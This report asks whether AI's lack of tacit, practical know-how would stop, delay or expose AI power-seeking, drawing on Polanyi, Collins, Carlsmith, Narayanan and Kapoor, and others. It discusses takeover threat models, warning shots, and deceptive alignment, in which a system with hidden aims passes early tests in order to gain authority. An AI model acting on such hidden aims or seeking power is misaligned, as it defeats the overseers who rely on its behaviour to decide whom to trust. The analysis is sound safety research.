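# Would a Lack of Practical Know-How Stop AI Power-Seeking, Delay It, or Expose It Early?

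## Tacit knowledge, power-seeking and the three possible outcomes

Tacit knowledge is skill or understanding that people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. A good baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe can only partly teach a beginner to do the same. Philosophers and sociologists have studied tacit knowledge since the mid-twentieth century, mostly to understand crafts, medicine and laboratory science.

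Tacit knowledge matters for AI because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, learn mostly from text. One worry about these systems is power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping influence, resources or freedom from correction that their developers and users did not intend. Politicians, generals and company founders seem to learn much of their skill on the job. If so, an AI could have read everything published about power and still be bad at getting it. In this report, the "know-how gap" is the difference between what an AI can say about gaining power and what it can reliably do.

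A lack of practical know-how might stop AI power-seeking for good, delay it until the AI gets enough practice, or expose the danger early because an AI tries before it is good enough and people see it fail. The best-known parallel is the debate over whether a lack of laboratory skill holds back people trying to make biological weapons.

### What people know but cannot tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance through small muscular acts that she could not list, and she may be quite wrong about how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) and relies on the muscular acts without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). If she turned her full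 attention to those acts, she could no longer ride properly. Motion studies can later identify some of the acts, but a learner still has to discover how to combine them.

Polanyi extended this beyond physical skills. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook cannot apply this knowledge until he has practised at the bedside. Everyone reads moods in faces with only a vague idea of which signs they are using.

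"Cannot tell" covers several different obstacles, though, and the sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts them into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner is missing and so never mentions it. People could write it down, at least a bit at a time.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Science can in principle describe it, even if the description is no help to a human learner.
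- **Collective** tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its sense of what is fitting. Hitting an opponent over the head with a baseball bat would win a martial arts bout, but it would not be a right move, and the group decides what is. Collins sees no way to make this kind explicit by small steps from what anyone knows now, though he declines to prophesy that nobody ever will.

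The three usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because getting any of them requires contact with people who already have it.

The bicycle example shows why the sorting matters for machines. Polanyi elsewhere gave a formula for staying upright, which Thornton discusses in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. It says that a rider moving at speed *v* who leans by an angle *α* should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. No human can ride by applying this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, and for Collins this makes the skill less tacit than it looked. Thornton objects that Collins has confused the task with a person's knowledge of it, since a robot's success doesn't change what the cyclist knows. The objection looks right about human knowledge, but for AI the task matters more, because a machine does not need to acquire a skill as people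 do if some other route gets the same result.

### Building a laser from published papers

The classic evidence that papers are not enough is *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a study of physicists at British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one running in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. The work was small in scale, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and interviewed people at all of them.

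Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. They often needed more than one visit. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

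*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of what the visitors were picking up. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, joined by a lead to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead was then too long, which made its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Someone who had spent time with a successful group would copy its odd-looking metal frame, which kept the lead short by holding the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. The copier did not have to understand inductance, and in the early days many builders did not.

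People also learned from practice what they could ignore. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

This evidence has limits. Collins himself said that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. Some of the trouble was ordinary secrecy, as scientists answered a rival's questions but volunteered nothing. He later classed much of the missing know-how as relational, meaning that people can write it down once they notice it. He also accepted that a laboratory without contacts might succeed by re-inventing the device. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more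 than six months behind Origin on a more complicated design, though the simpler one seems not to have occurred to them. Trial and error can therefore sometimes replace contact, so an AI that could practise might not need a teacher.

In a later case, outsiders again eventually succeeded, but only after about 20 years. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how slowly a vibration in it dies away), and Western groups did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

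Researchers disagree about whether language models face the same barrier. Collins and Thorne argue that experts form much of their judgement through conversations in closed groups, which models have no access to. They grant that speech technology could change this and that they can imagine a model being placed inside an expert community, although it would still lack the long apprenticeship that experts go through first.

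Evidence from tutoring suggests otherwise. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o transcripts of novice and expert tutors replying to children's mistakes in mathematics, and had it write out the steps that experts follow. Those steps led to better replies than the steps expert tutors had given in interviews, both when GPT-4o used them and when human novices did. Text can evidently convey tacit knowledge if it records what experts do, and not only what they say about it. Still, the task was a short reply to a schoolchild, and the method relied on transcripts, which people plotting to bring down a government have good reasons not to keep.

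(Philosophers also use "tacit knowledge" in a technical sense that comes from Martin Davies. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire knowledge in that sense. Whether they have a practised politician's skill is a separate matter.)

### Counting votes

Researchers have studied political skill in this way much less than they have studied lasers. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, discusses what someone who can get through a contentious argument in a union hall knows. It describes this knowledge as more plausibly something like a rough map than a sum of separate beliefs. A made-up case helps show what the map might include.

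Suppose a prime minister faces a confidence vote, and an adviser has to work out which legislators will switch sides. Some of the knowledge the adviser needs is relational, such as who expected a ministry and did not get one, who owes whom a favour, and which donor has stopped returning calls. Insiders could write this down but have strong reasons not to. An AI with access to the right messages, or to one talkative aide, could learn much of it.

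Another part of the adviser's skill is closest to somatic tacit knowledge. She keeps her voice level while she asks for the legislator's vote, and she hears a slight hesitation before "of course you have my vote". Polanyi's point about faces applies, since she could not say exactly what gave the legislator away. But a machine with a microphone might detect the hesitation by some other method, much as the robot might ride the bicycle.

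The collective part of tacit knowledge looks hardest to acquire. It includes knowing whether "I need to talk to my constituents" means no in a particular parliament in a particular year, whether the offer of a committee chair is a normal bargain or an insult, and whether deserting the prime minister on a given day would count as treachery or good sense. The answer to the last question changes as other legislators choose sides, just as an army officer's choice in a coup depends on what he thinks the other officers will do. Nobody can look up that answer, because the people involved are still settling it.

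If that breakdown is roughly right, politics is harder for a text-trained AI than the laser was, because more of the skill is of the kind that Collins thinks nobody yet knows how to spell out. But human advisers also get these counts wrong, and an AI would only have to do better than its human rivals, without being right every time.

### Knowing what power does, and being good at getting it

How much any of this matters depends on what an AI needs in order to be dangerous. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the case for concern premise by premise. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at over 10%. The systems he has in mind have three properties, and he calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically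 aware:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the world would bring about.

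Power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith therefore expects that if a system of this kind is already planning in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, it will by default also have reasons to seek power. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence.

Strategic awareness concerns what the system understands. Carlsmith's rough test is whether it could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and whether it uses the same understanding when it plans. A decent political science lecturer understands human politics in this way, but many such lecturers would be very bad at running a coup. Advanced capability concerns performance, but only at some set of tasks, and Carlsmith says these systems need not outperform humans in every strategically relevant domain. A system could therefore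 meet all three conditions by excelling at biology and accurately understanding what power would do for it, even if it had never persuaded an undecided legislator.

People who raise the objection from tacit knowledge accept that the AI understands power and may want it, but they deny that understanding power is enough to get it.

Carlsmith allows for this point. He remarks in a footnote that a great hacker who writes badly is less of a threat if he seeks power through journalism. He also notes that a system may need trial and error to gain new capabilities, some of it limited by the pace of real-world feedback, and he calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". The objection is best read as a claim about how large that step is. It has little force against an AI whose advanced capability is political strategy, and not much more against one that could get what it wants by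 hacking, without winning anybody over. Its force therefore depends a good deal on whether the routes to power open to an AI require dealing with people.

### Which comes first

Even a large gap in practical know-how can close, so the dispute is mostly about the timing of three events: the gap closing, an AI making its first serious attempt to gain power, and people noticing the danger and responding well enough to contain it. An early attempt is one made before the gap closes, by an AI that does not yet have the skill to succeed reliably.

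A warning shot is a visible, survivable event that shows people an AI danger while they can still act on it, so an early attempt to seek power that fails unnoticed does not qualify. Carlsmith uses the term for cases in which people see and correct power-seeking in comparatively weak systems, including cases that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained setting.

| Order of events | What people experience | Outcome |
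|---|---|---|
| The gap never closes | Any attempts keep failing | Stopped |
| The gap closes, then the first attempt comes | A quiet period, then a capable attempt | Delayed, with no warning from a failed attempt |
| An early attempt, then a response, then the gap closes | A visible failure, and action in time | Delayed and exposed |
| An early attempt, then the gap closes, then a response | A failure that people miss, ignore or answer too slowly | Delayed, with the warning wasted |

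Delay and exposure can both happen, as the third row shows. Exposure requires a delay, because an AI must be ready to try before it is able to succeed. Suppose the first attempt comes at time *a* and the gap closes at time *g*, both measured from the point at which AI systems have an accurate picture of power. If people take a further time *r* to notice the attempt and respond, the warning helps only if *a* + *r* < *g*. For example, if the gap takes four years to close and a response takes two, a public failure after one year leads to a response a year before the gap closes, while a failure after three years leads to a response a year after it closes.

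These dates affect one another. A system that can tell it lacks the skill may wait, which pushes *a* towards *g* or past it. A failed attempt may teach the next system something and make *g* earlier. Since "reliably" doesn't rule out luck, a clumsy attempt could also succeed.

The first row of the table is hard to confirm because a permanent barrier and one that will last another five years produce the same evidence until the gap closes. In both cases, AI systems keep failing to gain power.

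## The view that missing know-how would keep AI from gaining power

Anyone who expects the know-how gap to protect people needs a reason to think it will last, because a temporary barrier looks the same as a permanent one while it is in place. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades to arrive.

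Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people can stop a very capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

### From unwritten knowledge to earned trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that it is not written down, let alone in a form that an AI could learn passively. An AI therefore has to learn by doing the work and getting feedback. They expect this to happen separately in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share sensitive data with AI companies further limit how much an AI can learn in many places at once.

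They compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, as better driving allowed more realistic trials, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and there was a limit to how much developers could scale up each round of trials.

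Some of the knowledge an AI would need does not exist yet. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers, and they could work out these changes only by experimenting. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI trying to extend what people know about societies would likewise have to interact with people or organisations, or even experiment on them. They doubt that societies will allow such experiments to multiply quickly, and think that societies should not allow it. An AI trying to win the confidence vote in the earlier example would face the same difficulty, since it could not hold the vote fifty times to find out which offers cause offence.

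The last step in the argument is that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and people would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of anything important.

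Only this last step deals directly with AI that acts against its developers' intentions. The other steps come from an account of why AI will change the economy slowly, where developers want the system to learn and their customers have reasons to help. Fewer people would willingly teach an AI that sought power against their wishes, so missing know-how might hold it back more. But it would also have no reason to respect the safety rules that slow down a car company. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics need a deeper analysis. That is reasonable in an essay mostly about the economy, but it is a large omission in an argument about power.

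### Knowledge in other people's heads

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, makes a related argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), an article in his newsletter Understanding AI. He thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. A chess program has access to the whole board and all the rules, so more computing power reliably makes it stronger. Running an organisation or fighting a war depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge about one subject is often useless for another. A student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200. To learn more, she has to make new discoveries, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. This is slow and usually requires a lot of help from others.

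Lee borrows the rest of his argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Lee expects the same problem to prevent any single AI from mastering everything. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so they will probably build, or help build, the best AI for designing them. Armies and defence contractors know how to manufacture weapons, and they are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI trying to build a robot army.

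Much scattered knowledge, though, is tacit only in Collins's relational sense, so an AI could ask people for it. In the comments under the Understanding AI article, someone who appears to be Lee answers that an AI could not do this much faster than a human. The commenter says a company would probably notice a stranger asking its staff oddly specific questions and tell them not to talk, and that workers could not put some of their knowledge into words even if they wanted to.

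A bigger problem is that Hayek was explaining why planners run economies badly, and seizing power takes much less knowledge than using it well. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, use Hayek much as Lee does. They argue that an AI planning the whole of society would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person. But they concede in a footnote that one could take over the world without being able to optimise it, since many governments hold on to territory they badly mismanage. An AI seeking power would need only the knowledge relevant to its attempt, such as which officers will obey an order, though that may still be very hard to get.

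### Intelligence without standing

Even an AI with the right knowledge might lack the position to use it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and the systems that let them work together, and hardly at all from his own intelligence. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

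People also learn things by living in a society that they would not learn from the internet, and Grace says it is not obvious that AI systems will have the same access to this knowledge. Her best guess, however, is that they will be better than humans at extracting information and at coordinating. If so, the more lasting obstacle is how people treat AI systems. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect that person, and people may decide not to do these things for AI because they do not understand AI systems well enough to be sure what the systems value or how they will behave. An employer might therefore prefer a human using simpler software, even if an AI agent would do the job slightly better.

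Lee supports this with history in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), his review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power, and the politicians easily stayed in charge. Lee also argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which could ask rival AI systems for advice. The wartime example shows that intelligence does not automatically bring power, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that seeks power, because Fermi and Turing were not trying to replace Roosevelt and Churchill.

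### How much better than people could AI get?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance makes some error unavoidable in both tasks, and that skilled people already make few errors beyond that. Chess is different because humans are slow, which leaves machines a lot of room to do better.

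The condition about self-interest makes the persuasion prediction harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an earlier evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up something small, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so persuading them to donate is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. They also admit that their predictions need to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

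Researchers can check both predictions against what AI systems do. But even if the predictions are right, they are only limited reassurance, because an AI that forecasts and persuades only as well as the best humans still matches the people who have taken over countries in those skills.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives a more general argument for ceilings. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the uncertainty starts at *δ*, doubles every *T* hours, and makes a forecast useless once it reaches *Δ*. The forecast then stays useful for *T* × log₂(*Δ*/*δ*) hours. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10*T* hours, so greater effort brings little extra foresight. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days.

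Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. Nobody has settled how much this affects a whole person's behaviour, but Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. That could make it harder for even a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

A commenter on their post replied that intelligence is mostly about steering. An expert pinball player cannot predict the ball's path very far ahead, but she can keep it where she can hit it again. Chaos also affects everyone in a struggle for power. If a legislator's vote is unpredictable to an AI, it is probably unpredictable to the prime minister too. Grace makes the related point that in competitive tasks, someone can keep gaining from being slightly better than an opponent. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could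 plan a takeover in detail years ahead, but a much weaker reason to think that it would lose to people.

### Three claims that lead to different outcomes

Discussions of this view often run together three claims:

1. AI cannot learn the skills it would need to gain power.
2. AI can learn these skills, but only slowly.
3. These skills are of little use to an AI unless people give it authority.

A lack of know-how would stop AI power-seeking if AI could never learn the skills, but the claim that it never could has the least support. Chaos and unavoidable error might keep AI from becoming much better than people, but they are no reason to expect it to stay worse. Collins's collective tacit knowledge comes closest to a skill that machines could not acquire, but even Collins does not rule out that they could.

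If AI can learn the skills slowly, lacking them at first would only delay its gaining power. Most of the argument from tacit knowledge supports only a delay, including the points about learning in each organisation and the burden of social experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not claiming that progress will stop at the advanced AI they describe, and that they do not know what comes after it. Lee thinks it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks. One of his readers complained about treating a slow threat as no threat, and imagined a CIA analyst reporting that Russia plans to destroy the United States but will need several years to prepare. The complaint is fair, although a delay of decades would be very valuable if people used it well.

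The claim about authority could support the conclusion that AI power-seeking would be stopped, even if AI became highly skilled. The claim is central to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems. An AI could not remove such limits just by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the limits should be external, so the claim is partly advice to institutions, and that advice protects people only while institutions follow it.

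Authority and skill are also hard to separate, because a large part of political skill is getting other people to hand over authority. In one future Grace sketches, AI systems own no property and cannot vote, but they speak so persuasively that people are constantly at risk of giving them power. The claim about authority therefore depends a good deal on the prediction about persuasion. It also depends on computer security, since an AI that can break into a system does not need anyone to grant it access.

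Slow learning is also in some tension with earned trust, because an AI proves its reliability by working in real organisations, where it could pick up know-how that nobody has written down.

### The case that these barriers are weaker than they look

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

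The group replies that slow learning is a problem of data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each experience. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The group sees no reason why AI should remain less data-efficient than humans, or why human efficiency should be the limit. It treats social knowledge as a skill like any other, and notes that ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day. Many people in those conversations volunteer the kind of local knowledge that Lee expects an AI to struggle to get.

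The teenage driver may be a misleading example. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles pointed out that learners briefly turn the handlebars the "wrong" way to enter a corner, without being told to and without noticing. He suggested that people may be connecting a new machine to abilities they already have. If so, human learners are drawing on more than a few hours of data. The same could be true of politics, since people have always lived in groups. Data efficiency also cannot replace experience that the AI never gets. An AI that learns very quickly might need to observe only one leadership contest from the inside, but someone would still have to give it that access.

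The group's case is stronger on human limits. It agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think that humans have already reached the minimum. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better than professional pundits, whom someone writing in 1980 might have thought the best possible forecasters. Later work on combining forecasts improved on individuals again. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that its limit could be almost anywhere, including where humans are now.

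The group also disputes the idea that AI must earn trust before people rely on it. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions.

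Grok is a counterexample to the claim that visible failure in a minor role keeps a system from being used. The figure for doctors is weaker evidence, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with who makes consequential decisions. But an adviser whom everybody consults can have a lot of influence without formal authority, as politicians' staff often do. If AI gains power this way, it may do so without anyone deciding to grant it.

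### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Even if organisations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a system with hidden aims would have a reason to behave well in minor roles, because misbehaving would keep it from getting a major one. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to act on its own aims.

Suppose that one system in ten has hidden aims, and that 90% of the others pass the early tests. If systems with hidden aims also pass 90% of the time, one in ten of those that pass still has hidden aims, so passing is no evidence of a system's motives. If clumsiness exposes half of the systems with hidden aims, their share among those that pass falls to about 6%. Early tests are good at removing systems that are incompetent or take orders too literally, like the paperclip robot, but they remove deceptive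 systems only if those systems are bad at deceiving. A lack of social know-how would therefore make the tests more effective for a while, but they would become less effective as AI gained that know-how.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this objection and note that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers should work on before and after release. Advances in AI also improve methods for detecting deception, and developers can examine a system's internals. Other defences, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure, do not depend on knowing the system's goals.

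The AI Futures Project thinks that ordinary security of this kind is useful early on but would fail against a much more capable opponent. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its own employees are spies. The disagreement is partly about how capable the AI would be, which is the question the argument from missing know-how was meant to settle. A record of good behaviour in lesser jobs is not enough to support that argument. The argument also needs either a reliable way to detect hidden aims or outside controls that would hold even if detection failed.

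### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since restated their position in terms that fit a delay better than a permanent barrier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a non-profit research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Aligning AI models is only one part of the defence they favour, and they say that society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, must become central.

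They do not want to keep every bottleneck. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to ask how to speed up testing. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. People may therefore loosen some of the external limits on AI for good reasons, without any AI having to overcome them.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to look for early signs of it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. Gaining political power is mostly an open-ended task, so a lasting weakness at such tasks would help the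 know-how gap persist.

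## The view that copies and experience would turn the gap into a delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to pick up unwritten skills slowly, often one organisation at a time. They may underrate an advantage that software has over people. If an AI system learns something from a botched negotiation, its developer may be able to give the lesson to every copy of the system, whereas a junior diplomat would learn it alone. If this works for political skill, the know-how gap will eventually close, and the important question is how long that will take.

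### How one copy's lesson could reach the rest

Suppose a trade association uses an AI agent to help its lobbyists. The agent spends weeks trying to get a meeting with a minister before it finds out that the minister's private secretary decides who gets one. The lesson could reach other copies in four steps:

1. A copy meets the situation while doing real work.
2. The association or the developer keeps a record, such as the emails and the agent's log.
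3. A person or an automated process works out what went well or badly, and why.
4. The developer trains the next version of the model on the record, or the system writes the lesson into a stored memory that other copies can read.

Deployment experience is the name for what an AI, or its developer on its behalf, learns from real work in this way.

The last step is much easier for facts than for skills. Knowing who controls the minister's diary is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and a copy could pass it on by writing one sentence in a shared memory. It is harder to explain in a note how to ask the private secretary for a favour without causing offence, and a model would probably need training on many examples to learn it.

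Human apprenticeship has no equivalent of the fourth step. The British laser groups had to learn one laboratory at a time. A party whip who has spent 20 years learning to count votes can train a few deputies, but each also needs years of practice, and the others don't automatically gain what one deputy learns later.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, developed the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a company that could copy its best engineer a million times with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", or copy a whole team whose members already work well together. A central model would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. Patel was only 25% sure that fully automated firms will work roughly this way.

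His essay is about AI systems that can already do almost anything a person can do. It explains how a skill would spread once one copy had it, but if an AI knows politics only from books, one of its copies would first have to learn the skill.

### How many copies there could be

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. He assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and argued that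 so many AI systems could be dangerous even if none was smarter than a person.

More recent estimates vary widely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in June 2025 that developers would soon be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations. Dividing as Karnofsky did gives about 300,000 copies for a year, a thousand times fewer than his own estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people, although Amodei adds that they may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

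Having 300 million copies instead of 300,000 may not help an AI much in learning politics, because it could run out of useful experience before it runs out of copies.

### Can a model learn on the job?

Patel himself doubts that current models can learn from experience as workers do. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his show. They did some tasks fairly well but did not improve with practice as his human editors had. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He says nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

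A model can pick up a user's preferences within a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Some systems carry a summary forward, but Patel found that these summaries dropped important details. His coding assistant sometimes undid an improvement they had made together because the summary did not record the reason for it. This is a serious problem for the stored-memory version of the fourth step, at least where the lesson is a skill. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does.

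Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that he would give even odds by the end of 2028, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research. He also described a cruder route, where developers retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes more and more real work. The model would not need to learn on the job if its next version could learn from that work soon afterwards.

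Greenblatt also replied to Patel. He thinks that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good outcomes. He thinks AI is worse than people at judging reliably whether its own work was good and at learning a lot from each case. He considers both differences of degree, and AI was improving at both. Developers can also make up for inefficient learning by training a model on far more data than any person could see and then giving every copy what the model learned.

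Patel's doubts therefore support the view that the gap would delay AI power-seeking rather than stop it. He thinks an AI that could learn on the job and combine what its copies learn might quite rapidly become a superintelligence in practice, even without better algorithms. But he also expects companies to release flawed early versions of this ability first, which would give plenty of notice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that a company would release an early form within a year and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

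He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably learn little new. That seems right for ordinary consulting, but less so for rare situations. If a certain kind of crisis comes up in one deployment out of 100,000, a thousand copies have about a 1% chance of encountering it, while a million copies are almost certain to. Struggles for power may depend unusually heavily on rare situations, so the later copies could still add useful experience.

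### Getting skill out of records

Experimental evidence supports the part of the loop that turns a record into a usable lesson. In the tutoring study described earlier, Cho and colleagues analysed replies from 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. One group got no guide to answering children's mistakes, and each of the other groups got one of four guides. A language model scored the replies out of ten for usefulness and care, and Cho and colleagues measured how far the novices fell behind expert tutors.

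| Guide the novices received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without transcripts | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from transcripts, in exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from transcripts, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

Only the last guide, which GPT-4o wrote after reading 320 conversations, did significantly better than the one from interviews. In a separate test, in which GPT-4o also wrote the replies, a guide based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, and the replies stopped improving beyond a certain number of conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, got no benefit from the guides it wrote. So this method does not need an enormous number of examples, though it may need a fairly capable model.

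But the skill it extracted was modest. The clearest gain was in how caring the replies sounded, with advice such as acknowledging the child's effort first. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two universities' teaching websites produced about the same overall quality as the extracted guide, though the guide made the replies more useful. So some of what the model learned from the experts was already in public text. It is hard to know how much of a party whip's skill is also there.

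In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) consider what happens to a whole economy when AI can turn local know-how into data. They start from the Hayek argument that Lee uses, but think AI weakens it. If a shop manager's knowledge of her customers exists only in her head, it makes sense for her to run the shop. Once software can collect that knowledge and send it to headquarters, much of the reason for local control disappears. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

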